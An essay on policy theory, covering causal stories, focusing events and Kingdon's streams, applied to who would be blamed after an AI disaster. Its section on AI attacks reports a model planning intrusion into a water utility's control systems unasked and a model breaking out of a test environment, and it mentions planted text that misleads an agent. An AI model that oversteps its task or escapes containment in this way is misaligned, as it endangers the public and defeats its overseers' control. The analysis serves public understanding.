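# Causal stories after a disaster, and the rival accounts of an AI catastrophe

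## How a bad condition becomes a policy problem

A causal story is an account of how a harm came about and who, if anyone, is responsible. The political scientist Deborah Stone introduced the term in 1989, and it is now used in studying how governments respond to disasters. When a tanker runs aground or an airliner crashes, the company, the victims, the regulator and the politicians all tend to give accounts of the cause that suit them. The theory is that the account that gains acceptance determines who is blamed and which laws follow.

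Several parties have usually been involved with an AI system by the time it does serious harm. One company trained the underlying model, another deployed it, and someone typed the instructions. Each could give a truthful account of the disaster in which someone else made the decisive mistake. A government that wanted new rules afterwards would have to choose whom to regulate.

### Conditions and problems

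People put up with many bad things without expecting the government to act. Policy scholars call these things conditions, and a condition becomes a problem when people expect the government to act on it. In Stone's view, this happens when people stop attributing the condition to fate or accident and come to believe that humans caused it and could do something about it.

*The powers of problem definition* (Weiss, 1989) describes how federal paperwork went from an annoyance to a policy problem. From the 1930s to 1974, Americans complained about the forms that federal agencies sent them, and officials treated the complaints as a regrettable but minor result of collecting the information the government needed. Then Gerald Ford became president and made regulatory reform a personal cause. He told small business owners that there were 5,146 different federal forms and that the country was disappearing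 under "an avalanche of paperwork". Committees in both houses of Congress held hearings on the subject every year, and in 1980 Congress passed the Paperwork Reduction Act.

Weiss uses the episode to explain problem definition, the process by which a bad condition comes to count as a public problem of a certain kind, with a certain cause. A definition includes what causes the trouble, what harm it does, and at least a rough theory of how to improve matters. Washington defined the paperwork problem in two ways, one after the other. Under the first definition, the cause of unreasonable burden was poor coordination, because two agencies would ask the same people for the same information. The remedy was a central office that checked for duplicates. Under the second, the cause was that officials enjoyed the benefits of information while the public bore the burden of supplying it. The remedy was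 to make asking harder by requiring agencies to show a practical use for what they collected and by capping the total burden they imposed, a limit that people who accepted the first cause had no reason to want.

A central clearing office and a cap on burden are both policy instruments, measures a government uses to deal with a problem. Others are liability (making someone pay for harm), criminal law, licensing, compulsory audits, bans and relief payments to victims. Peters's *The Problem of Policy Problems* observes that scholars had developed their ideas about instruments much further than their ideas about the problems those instruments address, and tries to connect the choice of instrument to the nature of the problem. The paperwork campaign shows why this connection matters. When Ford ordered agencies to cut the number of forms by a tenth, many complied by stapling several short forms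 together into a long one. Ford then switched to counting the hours people spent filling in forms.

A government can act before people agree on how to define a problem. Weiss found people still arguing over what the problem was while officials drafted, passed and carried out measures to solve it, and no side's victory was inevitable.

### The policy agenda

The policy agenda is the set of problems that officials are paying serious attention to at a given time. It is short because there are few officials and their time is limited. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that officials pay serious attention to only a fraction of the problems they could consider, and that which problems get this attention does not follow any objective ranking of importance.

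Political actors compete to place issues on the agenda, and some want an issue kept off it. Birkland (2005), in *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, counts removing issues from the agenda among their ordinary aims. More attention to an issue usually means more negative attention, so an industry has good reason to prefer none. Birkland adds that how an issue reaches the agenda can influence which policies governments adopt.

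The same issue can also be described in several ways. Cairney and Zahariadis give the case of tobacco, which over five decades has been described as a popular product that supports jobs and tax revenue, a legal substance that adults are free to harm themselves with, a public danger that calls for regulation, and part of an epidemic. These descriptions changed far more than cigarettes did. Something similar may already be happening with AI. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) reports Schiff's finding that social media discussion of the economic side of AI leads members of Congress to take an interest, but discussion of its ethics does not, even though policymakers' own attention to AI ethics has been growing. The public seems able to get AI onto the agenda, but not to choose which part of it officials look at.

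### Kingdon's three streams

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how issues get onto the agenda and sometimes become law. His 1984 book on the federal government described three streams of activity that run side by side, mostly independently, and can develop in any order. Kingdon rejected the civics-class sequence in which officials notice a problem, civil servants work out the options, and the officials pick the best one.

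The problem stream consists of the conditions competing for officials' attention. Statistics, a sudden disaster, or complaints about an existing programme can draw attention to one of these conditions.

The policy stream consists of proposed remedies. Researchers, congressional staff, interest groups and budget office staff exchange ideas for years, changing them along the way. Kingdon called this softening. A proposal has to look technically workable, fit the values of specialists in the field, have a tolerable cost, and have some chance of being accepted by the public and elected politicians. Many of these remedies were first proposed to solve some other problem or to help a candidate get elected.

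The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, interest-group pressure, and what politicians take to be the national mood. These give officials a motive to act. Officials who see a problem and have a workable remedy may still not want to adopt it, and often only a change in who holds power alters that.

A policy window is the short period when people are paying attention to a problem, a viable remedy exists, and those in office have the motive and opportunity to choose it. Most windows close before anyone uses them. The people who try to use them are called policy entrepreneurs. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis define them as individuals who put considerable time, energy and resources into policy change, chiefly by persuading others that the remedy they favour fits a problem people are now paying attention to.

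After a disaster, timing matters most. Attention moves on quickly and good legislation takes years, so a remedy that passes has usually been drafted already. In Kingdon's words, quoted by Cairney and Zahariadis, "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Anyone who has already drafted a bill therefore has a strong reason to describe the latest disaster as a problem the bill would solve. They may do so sincerely, because people who have spent ten years worrying about a particular danger tend to see it in whatever has just gone wrong.

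A crisis can open a policy window, but it does not have to. Signé also points to later work by Herweg and colleagues that divides Kingdon's window in two. In the agenda window, a problem and a remedy are combined into a proposal. In the decision window, the proposal needs enough votes from the parties and must get past anyone who holds a veto, so an issue that got through the agenda window can still fail.

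Kingdon's scheme is widely used. DeLeo and colleagues counted 334 journal articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022. It is also loose, and critics have complained for years that scholars use its terms without agreeing on their definitions. It is probably safer to use the scheme to describe what has to coincide before a law changes than to predict when that will happen.

### The parties to an AI disaster

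The developer, or lab, is the company that trains an AI model. The deployer is the organisation that uses a model in a product or operation. One company may be both, as when a lab runs its own chatbot. The user is the person who gives instructions to a deployed AI system.

Lawyers and record-keepers define these roles slightly differently. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, counts as a developer anyone responsible for producing "either the parts or the whole" of a system, so a single system can have several. The EU AI Act instead uses the word "provider", which Article 3 defines as a person or body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer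 uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity, so someone asking a chatbot for recipes at home is a user, not a deployer. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that when a company pays another firm to build its system, it is uncertain how much control or involvement makes the paying company the provider.

Three more parties matter. A regulator is a public body that writes or enforces the rules. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, for instance, publishes the AI Act's definitions of provider and deployer, and guidance on what counts as an AI system. An outside attacker is someone who breaks into an AI system or tricks it into doing harm. An advocate is a person or group pressing for a particular policy, such as a ban on some kind of AI or protection from new rules.

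Suppose an electricity company gives an AI agent control over part of its network, the agent disconnects the wrong lines during a heatwave, and people die. The developer trained a model that would take a drastic step without checking. The electricity company let the agent switch lines without an engineer's approval. The user in the control room typed an ambiguous instruction. Perhaps an attacker had planted misleading text in the data the agent was reading, and perhaps the regulator had never asked how the company used AI. All of this could be true at once. If any one of these failures had not happened, the power might have stayed on, so people could truthfully blame the deaths on the developer, the company, the user, the attacker or the regulator.

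The researcher Carl Macrae studied the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian and identified twenty-four sources of risk, some technical and others organisational or cultural. Richards and colleagues point out that his study relied on an investigation that transport regulators had carried out and published, which is unusual. Most incidents in the database have only press coverage, which leaves the parties much more room to disagree about what happened.

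They may not start from the same facts. Signs that something is going wrong can be scattered across the lab, a cloud provider, partner companies and the businesses that build on the model. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single actor can see all of them. A developer may know a model's test results and nothing about the control room, while the reverse would be true of the electricity company.

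Knowing who was involved in an AI incident does not guarantee that anyone will answer for it. Richards and colleagues reviewed 962 incidents from a database and found only 48 tagged with a response, such as a public acknowledgement from a developer or deployer. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and deployed the system drew few or no formal responses. Demand for legislation was greatest after incidents, mostly deepfakes, whose developer and deployer were unknown. The database depends on what journalists choose to cover, so these patterns may not hold for AI failures in general.

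Some parties are also better able than others to promote their account of a disaster. According to Signé, Khanal and colleagues call the big technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they are active in all three of Kingdon's streams. The companies draw attention to some AI issues over others, offer their own platforms as the solution, and pay for lobbying and research. If a large lab's model had just contributed to a disaster, the lab would be a suspect and also one of the parties best equipped to argue about its cause.

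Existing definitions of an AI incident differ in which parties they cover. Sidhu and colleagues stress that the definition helps determine who has duties and who is liable. The definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is wide enough to cover every party in the electricity example, since it includes harm to which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads directly or indirectly. The EU's definition of a serious incident is likewise based on the harm done by an AI system of any kind. California's law SB 53 is mostly about frontier models, roughly the most capable models of the day. Its list of critical safety incidents includes loss of control of such a model that causes death or injury, and frontier developers must report these incidents. The electricity company would have no such duty unless it had trained a frontier model itself.

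### The argument in five steps

Together, these ideas form an argument about what would follow an AI disaster. Its first four steps are general claims about disasters and politics, and the fifth applies them to AI.

1. A disaster can move an issue up the policy agenda. Scholars call a disaster that can do this a focusing event: in Birkland's definition, one that does or could do harm, affects a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public almost simultaneously.

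2. The event does not fix its own cause, so political actors supply rival causal stories, which range from pure accident to deliberate wrongdoing. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled its oil off Alaska in 1989, Birkland notes, the stories on offer included an act of God, a drunken captain and government interference. More than historical accuracy is at stake. Stone, in a passage that Warnement (2015), in *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*, quotes, calls such disputes "fights about the possibility of control and the assignment of responsibility".

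3. The story that the public and officials accept determines whom they blame. To blame an actor is to hold it at fault, which goes further than saying that it was one of the causes. The control-room employee's instruction helped to cause the blackout whether or not anyone thinks the employee did wrong.

4. Story and blame together select the policy instrument. If this is right, two disasters that did the same damage, but whose accepted causes differed, would tend to produce different kinds of law.

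5. The outcome of the contest after an AI disaster would therefore decide whether new rules fall on frontier models and the labs that train them, or on the organisations and people who deploy and use them.

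## Focusing events: which disasters change the agenda

Kingdon, who coined the term focusing event, used it loosely for disasters, symbols that suddenly catch on, and things that happen to a policymaker personally. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) recalls Kingdon's example of the CAT scanner, which came to symbolize the rising cost of high-technology medicine. Such a symbol is hard to count because it has no date or location. Birkland wanted to test Kingdon's idea with data, so he limited the term to disasters.

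### Birkland's definition

Birkland's 1997 definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, quote in full, sets five conditions.

A focusing event must be sudden. An earthquake comes without warning, and a hurricane comes with a few days' warning. Because the event is sudden, people discover the problem all at once and in alarm, before those who prefer the existing rules have an answer ready.

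A focusing event must be relatively rare, because specialists learn little from one more instance of something that happens every month.

It must do harm or reveal that harm could follow, so a near miss can qualify.

The actual or possible harm from a focusing event must fall on a definable place or "community of interest", meaning people linked by something other than where they live. Flying is safer than driving, but a plane crash kills many people in one place at one time, while road deaths are scattered, so aviation produces more focusing events than driving.

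Finally, officials and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. Officials who hear first can prepare their response or play the event down.

An event that meets all five conditions is only a potential focusing event. It becomes an actual one if attention follows, and Birkland looked for that attention in the two years afterwards. Because of this distinction, the theory also covers events that fail to draw attention, such as an earthquake that everyone in government ignores.

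### Oil spills and nuclear accidents

*After Disaster* (Birkland 1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. For each event, Birkland recorded the deaths, the property damage and the number of people it might reasonably affect, then measured how much the agenda grew around it. He also tracked who testified to congressional committees before and after a disaster, and whether they mentioned it by name. His main result, according to the Scholars Strategy Network's profile *Thomas A. Birkland*, was that events with more news coverage and more damage got more attention, but the internal politics of each field also substantially affected what happened next. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998) adds that most focusing events changed which issues dominated their field, and that interest groups often tried to widen or contain the argument.

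The Exxon Valdez spill and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, show how much the politics after a disaster can differ. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill legislation for fourteen years before the spill, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after. Environmental groups testified more often than before and were more likely to name particular spills. Oil companies' representatives testified less often, and when they did, they preferred to talk about oil spills in general. Their caution is understandable, because television had shown viewers across the country oil-covered birds and sea mammals in what they thought of as untouched wilderness.

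At Three Mile Island, a reactor lost its coolant and some of its fuel melted. By all accounts the accident killed nobody, and it left no visible damage to show on television. The nuclear industry was much more willing to discuss the accident before Congress than the oil industry was to discuss the Exxon Valdez. The nuclear industry argued that the accident was a success because the plant's backup systems had worked.

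The Three Mile Island accident also came late. Birkland cites the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones, who found that civilian nuclear power in the United States was for practical purposes dead by 1974, though many people believe the accident ended its growth. The federal government had already moved from promoting the industry to regulating it, and both sides had settled into fixed positions, so an accident could change less. The two cases differ in both visible damage and earlier politics, and comparing only these two cases cannot separate the effects of each.

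### How often a disaster gets attention

Researchers tend to study disasters they already know changed politics, such as the September 11 attacks and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, so finding that these disasters had effects proves very little. Birkland partly concedes this objection when he calls his theory "entirely retrodictive", since nobody can tell how much attention an event will attract until afterwards. At worst, the first step of the argument becomes circular because it defines a focusing event as a disaster that gets attention.

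The best reply is to start from lists of disasters that other people compiled for other purposes, and count how many reached the agenda. Alexandrova (2015), in *Upsetting the agenda*, did this for the European Council, the regular meeting of the EU's heads of state and government. Her list had 4,725 potential focusing events outside the EU between 1975 and 2012. It included disasters that killed at least 1,000 people or affected at least 10,000, terrorist attacks that killed or injured at least 100, and a yearly entry for each armed conflict. She then searched the Council's published conclusions for them.

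The leaders discussed 97 of the events on the list, or about 2 per cent. They discussed 0.5 per cent of the natural disasters and industrial accidents, and 7.2 per cent of the violent acts. They were more likely to discuss an event with a higher death toll. Proximity also mattered, at least for violence: neighbouring countries accounted for 8 per cent of the events on the list and 44 per cent of those the leaders discussed. Leaders were less likely to discuss any given event if it happened in a year with more events, or in a country where such events were common.

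This is a hard test of the theory, because the European Council met only a few times a year and every event on the list happened abroad. After an earthquake killed more than 200,000 people in Haiti in January 2010, EU foreign ministers held an extraordinary meeting, but the heads of government devoted their next summit entirely to Greek debt. A disaster at home would surely get more attention. Even so, these figures make it hard to believe that large disasters normally dominate the agenda.

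In a Belgian study that Alexandrova cites, Van Assche started with the large jumps in the Belgian government's attention and found that about 40 per cent of them had to do with focusing events. This is compatible with the earlier result. Most disasters change nothing, but when attention does shift sharply, a disaster is often involved. The earlier result matters more for predicting what would follow a particular disaster.

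Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) studied changes in policy rather than attention in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. They used data from 85 countries that had scored themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk, under an international agreement of 2005. Countries that suffered more frequent or more severe floods, storms and other natural hazards in 2007–2011 did not improve their scores more in the following four years. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Chile and Japan are both rich and had both had an unusually bad few years by their own standards, but Chile's score rose sharply while Japan's hardly moved.

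I would not put too much weight on this, because governments assessed their own work and the study added up hazards over several years. A single shocking flood could have led to a good law without showing up in the averages. But the study counts against the common belief that countries reform in proportion to what they suffer.

### Attention, new laws and learning

Attention to a disaster doesn't always lead to a law, and a law can pass even when no one has learned much. DeLeo and colleagues use school shootings in the United States as their example of events that get attention but seldom lead to policy change. When an issue is bitterly contested, each side floods the debate with its own version of the problem, partly to keep out the other side's.

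In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland describes the conditions needed for attention to become policy. They include media coverage, an issue that matters to a large part of the public, advocacy groups, and policy ideas that people have already worked out. Reiners (2007), in *Review of Lessons of Disaster*, notes that the book separates policy change from learning, in which officials take in new information and let it alter their decisions. For example, a government that responds to a flood by giving more money to the agency that failed to prevent it has changed policy, but it may not have learned anything.

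American policy on natural hazards has often worked this way. Specialists have long argued for mitigation, which means reducing damage in advance through measures such as stricter building codes and limits on where people may build. Birkland cites a study that put the benefit at four dollars for every dollar spent. Yet from 1988 to mid-1996, spending under the main federal mitigation programme came to less than 2 per cent of spending on general disaster relief. Voters reward politicians for quick relief, and people lose interest in mitigation during rebuilding, which is the best time to build differently. After the Midwest floods of 1993, Congress raised mitigation funding from 10 to 15 per cent of the federal relief for each disaster, but a community still had to suffer a disaster to get any. Congress did not create a general programme to pay for mitigation beforehand until 2000.

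Only some dangers hold people's attention between disasters. Birkland counted *New York Times* stories from 1990 to 2002 and found that only 13 of 376 hurricane stories appeared when there was no hurricane to report. For earthquakes, 210 of 345 stories appeared when there was no earthquake to report, and many of them were about the science or the risk of a bigger earthquake. A field with such steady coverage has at least some chance to learn between events.

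An official inquiry is supposed to turn attention into learning, but it may finish after lawmakers have acted. Congress had passed the Patriot Act and created the Department of Homeland Security before the commission on the September 11 attacks published its final report. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Birkland also warns that inquiries can go wrong because people favour simple explanations. He thinks learning depends mostly on experience accumulated over several disasters, and other research cited by DeLeo and colleagues also finds that one-off events tend not to open a policy window. This is a reason to doubt that a single AI disaster would settle AI policy.

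### A pandemic, near misses and slow harms

DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 did not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, although many commentators called it one. It was harmful and fairly rare, but it was not sudden, at least for American officials, who had weeks between the first reports from Wuhan and the first known community spread in the United States. It was global, so the harm had no particular location. Health officials also knew about it before the public did. China reported the cluster of cases on 31 December 2019, the *New York Times* first covered it on 6 January, and heavy coverage began only in February and March.

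COVID-19 dominated the agenda anyway. The researchers counted references to new diseases in the *New York Times* and in the Congressional Record, the transcript of floor debates in Congress, for every quarter from 1995 to 2020. By their estimate, each additional 1.7 million or so COVID-19 cases in a quarter was associated with about 70 per cent more entries in the Record and more than 300 per cent more news stories. On the usual reading of their statistical model, both increases would be larger. Congress passed eleven related laws between March and the autumn of 2020, including a relief package of $2 trillion. Almost all paid for testing, care and economic support. None was meant to prevent the next pandemic, although it was early to expect that.

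So Birkland's conditions are not necessary for attention. DeLeo and colleagues suggest replacing the sharp line between sudden events and slowly worsening statistics with a scale based on how fast harm accumulates and how long it lasts. The harm from COVID-19 accumulated quickly and lasted, and people came to treat millions of separate infections as one event. They noticed round numbers, such as the first 100,000 deaths, more than the daily count.

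Near misses fit the definition of a focusing event because they reveal possible harm, but Three Mile Island shows their weakness as evidence. When reformers point to the disaster that nearly happened, the industry can reply that it didn't happen. Still, a danger that has hurt few people can attract much attention. H5N1 bird flu never infected more than about 120 people a year in the period DeLeo and colleagues studied, yet in their model a rise of roughly eight cases was associated with about a third more entries in the Congressional Record. Members of Congress were presumably worried that a pandemic might follow. The outbreak's slow pace also gave them time to prepare, and they revised the liability rules for vaccines.

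A long series of small harms fits the definition worst. No day stands out, and each case has its own possible explanation. Some of the harms people attribute to AI are like this. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports a conference discussion of harm to children from chatbots, at which Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute said cause and effect are hard to prove. With social media, it took whistleblowers and internal company studies to produce enough evidence for action. Conversations with a chatbot are usually private, so Strait expects the evidence to be even harder to get. Harms like these usually reach the agenda only when someone collects them into a statistic or a single case comes to represent the rest.

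### AI attacks that drew little response

People who work on AI risk often use "warning shot" to mean an incident bad enough to alarm governments but not so bad that it is too late to act. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, says that many researchers expect such incidents to be necessary before strict and costly measures become politically possible, and treats "warning shot" and "focusing event" as much the same thing. The phrase can mean an incident that ought to alarm governments or one that does, which is Birkland's distinction between potential and actual events. Between November 2025 and early July 2026, there were several incidents that ought to have alarmed governments, but hardly any did.

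*What Makes a Warning Shot?* (August 2026) discusses a case from November 2025, when the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful operations. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002. The news made front pages and led to one congressional hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing.

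Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies, including the tax and elections authorities. AI did about three-quarters of the work. The attacker took hundreds of millions of records, some of them about victims of domestic violence. The attacker also targeted a large water utility, but that part of the attack failed. According to the security firm Dragos, Claude identified the systems that run the utility's physical equipment and planned a way into them without being asked.

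On 1 July 2026 the security firm Sysdig described JadePuffer, which it believed to be the first documented attacker whose AI carried out a ransomware operation from start to finish. (Ransomware locks up a victim's data until the victim pays.) Even most people in AI policy missed the report.

One suggested reason for the weak response is that the harm was small or hard to see. This explanation fits GTG-1002, whose effects the public never felt, but it fits Mexico poorly, because the harm there was much greater and the coverage much thinner. The harm in Mexico was still hard to see, though, since nobody can film stolen records and most of the people affected may never find out what happened to their data. In that respect the breaches resemble Three Mile Island more than the Exxon Valdez.

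A second suggestion is that the incidents made poor stories. The essay's author admits to relying too much, like other AI policy specialists, on graphs of rising capability, which mean little to most politicians. But Chinese spies using an American AI to hack their targets is a good story. Newspapers treated it as one, and it still faded by the new year.

The essay puts most weight on who told the story. Small security firms, not Anthropic, supplied the details of the Mexican breaches, and only specialist outlets covered JadePuffer. When Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview broke out of a test environment in the spring, the company disclosed it deep inside a 244-page document. But the labs themselves stressed the importance of the July intrusion into Hugging Face and the similar cases that followed, and members of Congress and state attorneys general soon demanded answers.

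I find this the most persuasive of the three, but GTG-1002 is a problem for it. Anthropic announced that campaign prominently and made the front pages, but very little policy followed. An authoritative narrator may be able to draw attention to an incident without getting anyone to legislate. Birkland's other conditions would still have to hold, and I doubt they did. He borrows the phrase "policy without publics" for natural hazards, where experts worry but no wider movement forms, and the same could be said of computer security. It is also not obvious which officials should take charge. Mengesha observes that AI harms lack the clear categories of nuclear accidents or disease outbreaks, and Congress seems to have had the same difficulty, since one hearing covered both AI espionage and quantum computing.

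According to Bracy, governments and regulators around the world did take notice in those months when Anthropic announced that Mythos could find thousands of weaknesses in the software on which the internet depends. President Trump later signed an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of frontier AI. No one had been attacked, so the announcement was hardly a disaster in Birkland's sense. It looks more like one of the symbols he dropped from Kingdon's definition, perhaps mistakenly. The earlier attacks may also have contributed to the reaction by making the danger easier to believe. Simon MacDougall, who chaired the discussion that Bracy reports, said that timing, public pressure and "how shocks combine" all matter.

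The attacks also met Birkland's conditions less well than they first appear to. Officials and the public learn of an explosion at the same time, but a cyberattack happens out of sight, and most people hear of it only if somebody publishes a report. The Mexican breaches ended in February, and Dragos's account of the attack on the water utility came out in May. By then investigators had known about the attack for some time, but almost nobody else had heard of it.

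All these explanations have the same weakness as the older case studies, because the people offering them already knew which incidents governments had ignored. A handful of incidents cannot show which factor mattered. Perhaps no special explanation is needed. If only about one potential event in fifty reached Europe's leaders, we should expect roughly what happened, which is that three attacks in nine months led to one shared hearing.

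If it matters who describes an incident, AI labs have unusual influence over whether it becomes a public event. Often only the lab knows that its model was involved, and it can either publish a prominent warning or mention the incident in a paragraph of a long technical document. A prominent warning helps draw public attention to the incident and lets the lab give the first account of its cause.

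## Causal stories: accident, intent, negligence and system failure

Anyone who explains a disaster has to leave out most of its causes. A warehouse burns down because a spark landed on some packaging, but also because the packaging was flammable, the air contained oxygen and nobody had installed sprinklers. If any one of these had been different, there would have been no fire, or a smaller one. Yet people usually name the spark as the cause and hardly ever mention the oxygen, a practice philosophers call causal selection.

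John Stuart Mill argued in 1843 that people had no principled way of singling out one condition as the cause of an event. In his view the real cause was the whole set of conditions that produced the event, and choosing one was "capricious" because people followed different rules for different purposes. The philosopher Hanley points out in *What Caused the Bhopal Gas Tragedy?* that companies hoping to avoid responsibility would be glad to agree with Mill.

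The legal scholars Hart and Honoré replied in 1959 that people do follow a rule, at least in law: they pick out whatever was abnormal. In most factories oxygen is normal and sparks are not, so people say a spark caused the fire. In a factory where sparks fly all day and the process has to run without oxygen, they would say an oxygen leak caused it. Hart and Honoré also noticed that people tracing causes backwards tend to stop at somebody's voluntary act. The abnormality rule is hard to apply in politics because people disagree about what is normal. If every chemical plant in a country runs with a broken alarm, a broken alarm is normal there, and the rule doesn't pick it out as the cause.

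Which cause people pick also depends on their purpose. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap observed that after a car crash a road engineer will point to the road surface and a police officer to the driver. He attributed the difference to professional interest and went no further. Hanley thinks that once we know why people want to identify a cause, we can often say which choice is better, and he shows how using the Bhopal gas leak, the worst industrial disaster in history.

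### How safety scientists choose

On the night of 2–3 December 1984, about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The gas killed thousands of people and injured hundreds of thousands. Water had got into a storage tank and set off a runaway reaction.

Safety scientists have traditionally explained such events as a chain of proximate causes, errors and breakdowns close to the accident in time and place. According to investigators, a worker cleaning pipes did not insert a device that would have kept water out of the tanks if a valve failed. A valve leaked, water reached the tank, and the reaction followed.

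Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, considers such chains misleading. She emphasizes systemic causes, meaning how people designed and ran the plant. To save money, the plant's operators had disabled early-warning alarms and the tanks' refrigeration. The scrubbers and flare tower meant to neutralize escaping gas could handle only much smaller releases, and the water curtains did not reach the height at which the gas came out. Alarms sounded so often in normal operation that employees could not tell real alarms from false ones. Managers had also ignored safety audits.

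Both sides accept that all of these things were causes, but they disagree about which matter most. Leveson's purpose is to predict and prevent the next disaster, and Hanley uses the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation to explain why systemic causes suit that purpose. For Woodward, roughly, one thing causes another if intervening to change the first would change the second, or its probability. Some of these relationships are more stable than others, meaning that they hold in a wider range of circumstances. The missing device at Bhopal led to disaster only because of the state of everything around it. The same mistake in another part of the plant, or at another time, would probably have done little harm. But the poor state of the plant made a disaster likely whichever mistake came first.

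Better management makes mistakes rarer and makes the remaining ones less dangerous. Hanley calls the second effect damping. Suppose workers at a plant make 50 serious errors a year and one in 100 leads to a gas release, so a release happens every two years on average. Training that halved the number of errors would stretch this to four years. If repairs to the alarms and refrigeration meant that only one error in 10,000 led to a release, the average would be 200 years, even if the workers made as many errors as before.

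This is a good argument about prevention, though Hanley draws it from Leveson's reasoning about complex plants and does not compare accident rates. It will not hold for every disaster. A determined saboteur who finds one valve locked will look for another, so the person may be the more stable cause. The argument also does not transfer easily to other purposes. A court deciding who should compensate the victims needs to know who owed them a duty, and a cause that is useless for prevention can still settle that question. People arguing in public after a disaster have all these purposes at once and seldom say which one they have in mind.

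### Stone's four types

Stone's *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989, reprinted 2022) sorts the causal stories that people tell in politics by whether anyone was guiding the action that led to the harm and whether anyone intended the consequences. Together, these two questions give four types, shown here with her examples.

| | Intended consequences | Unintended consequences |
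| --- | --- | --- |
| Guided action | Intentional cause: assault, oppression, conspiracies that work, programmes that work | Inadvertent cause: intervening conditions, unforeseen side effects, neglect, carelessness, omission |
| Unguided action | Mechanical cause: intervening agents, machines, trained animals, brainwashed people | Accidental cause: nature, weather, earthquakes, machines that run amok |

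An accidental cause involves no human purpose, so nobody is responsible. With an intentional cause, someone acted in order to bring about the result. *Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter in a public administration textbook, counts as intentional the conduct of cigarette makers who kept selling after they had evidence of harm, though those companies wanted to sell cigarettes and would presumably have been happier if smoking were harmless. The two sides in a dispute often disagree about whether to treat a harm that someone foresaw and accepted as one they intended.

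A mechanical cause is the hardest to grasp. Someone's will operates indirectly, through a thing or a person that acts automatically. The textbook quotes Stone's description of things with "no will of their own" that humans have designed, programmed or trained to produce certain consequences. One of its examples is an official who applies a rule to the letter, without using judgement. The other is Hawaii's false missile alert of 2018, which an employee sent by mistake. Officials were slow to correct it, which they blamed on a flaw in the alert system. The alert is a poor example of a mechanical cause, because nobody intended the panic and Stone lists machines that run amok under accident.

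When a cause is inadvertent, people act deliberately but do not want the consequences. For example, the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 was meant to close achievement gaps between American schoolchildren, but it also led schools to teach to the test and neglect art, history and music.

Negligence is also an inadvertent cause. A negligent manager does not want anyone to get hurt, but could have foreseen the danger and should have dealt with it. The same cell of the table covers both the reformer whom nobody could fault and the manager who ignored repeated warnings. As a result, much of the argument after an industrial disaster falls within that cell and is about what somebody knew or should have known.

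Stone uses workplace injuries as an example. Employers say that workers understand the dangers of a machine but leave off protective gear because the job is quicker without it. Unions say that managers understand the dangers but do not maintain the equipment. In a more radical union version, managers knowingly save money on safety, which moves the story from carelessness towards intent. All three accounts could fit the same injury. Stone saw political conflict over causes largely as a struggle over whether to move a problem towards intent or back towards accident.

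Stories about one problem can also shift over decades. *Measles, Media and Memory* traces US newspaper coverage of measles after the vaccine arrived. At first, journalists described the disease as an accident of nature that had just become avoidable. Later they treated its persistence as inadvertent, blaming people who did not understand the value of vaccination and politicians who did not realize that budget cuts would spread disease. Most recently, they wrote about people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation. Some of this change was more than rhetoric, because once a vaccine existed, the fact that people still caught measles needed new explanations.

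Stone had associated inadvertent causes with liberals and intentional ones with conservatives, but the study found both kinds in two newspapers with different politics. It also found that vaccination policy became more liberal while the stories became more conservative, which counts against the view that the accepted story determines the policy.

### Why system failure is a weak story

Some explanations do not fit in the table because they do not trace the harm to any one action. Stone discusses these separately as complex causes. *Normal Accidents*, by the sociologist Charles Perrow, for example, describes technologies with so many interacting parts that some serious failures are inevitable. Other explanations concern the ingrained habits of large organizations, or historical patterns that reproduce themselves.

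Stone thought complex causal explanations were of little use in politics, however accurate they might be. They offer no single point of control, no plausible candidate to take responsibility, and no obvious place to start fixing things. She saw a tension between social scientists, who like such explanations, and people in politics, who need somebody to do something. A company under suspicion may like them too, because if failure was bound to happen sooner or later in such a complicated system, it was close to an accident.

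Leveson's account of Bhopal suggests that Stone was too pessimistic, at least about single companies. Leveson's causes are systemic, but many have an obvious remedy, such as switching the refrigeration back on or acting on the audits, and somebody was in charge of those things. Identifying who controlled the system turns a system-failure story into one about negligent management, which people in politics can use. Stone's point is stronger when the system spans many organizations and none of them runs the whole. AI is often like this, with the lab, the cloud provider and the deployer each in charge of a different part.

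### What people use causal stories for

Stone found that people use causal theories in politics in four ways.

People use causal stories to challenge or protect an existing social order. If people see the gas leak at Bhopal as an accident, companies can keep putting chemical plants next to crowded neighbourhoods.

People use causal stories to assign responsibility to particular actors, who may then have to stop what they are doing, do it differently, compensate the victims or face punishment.

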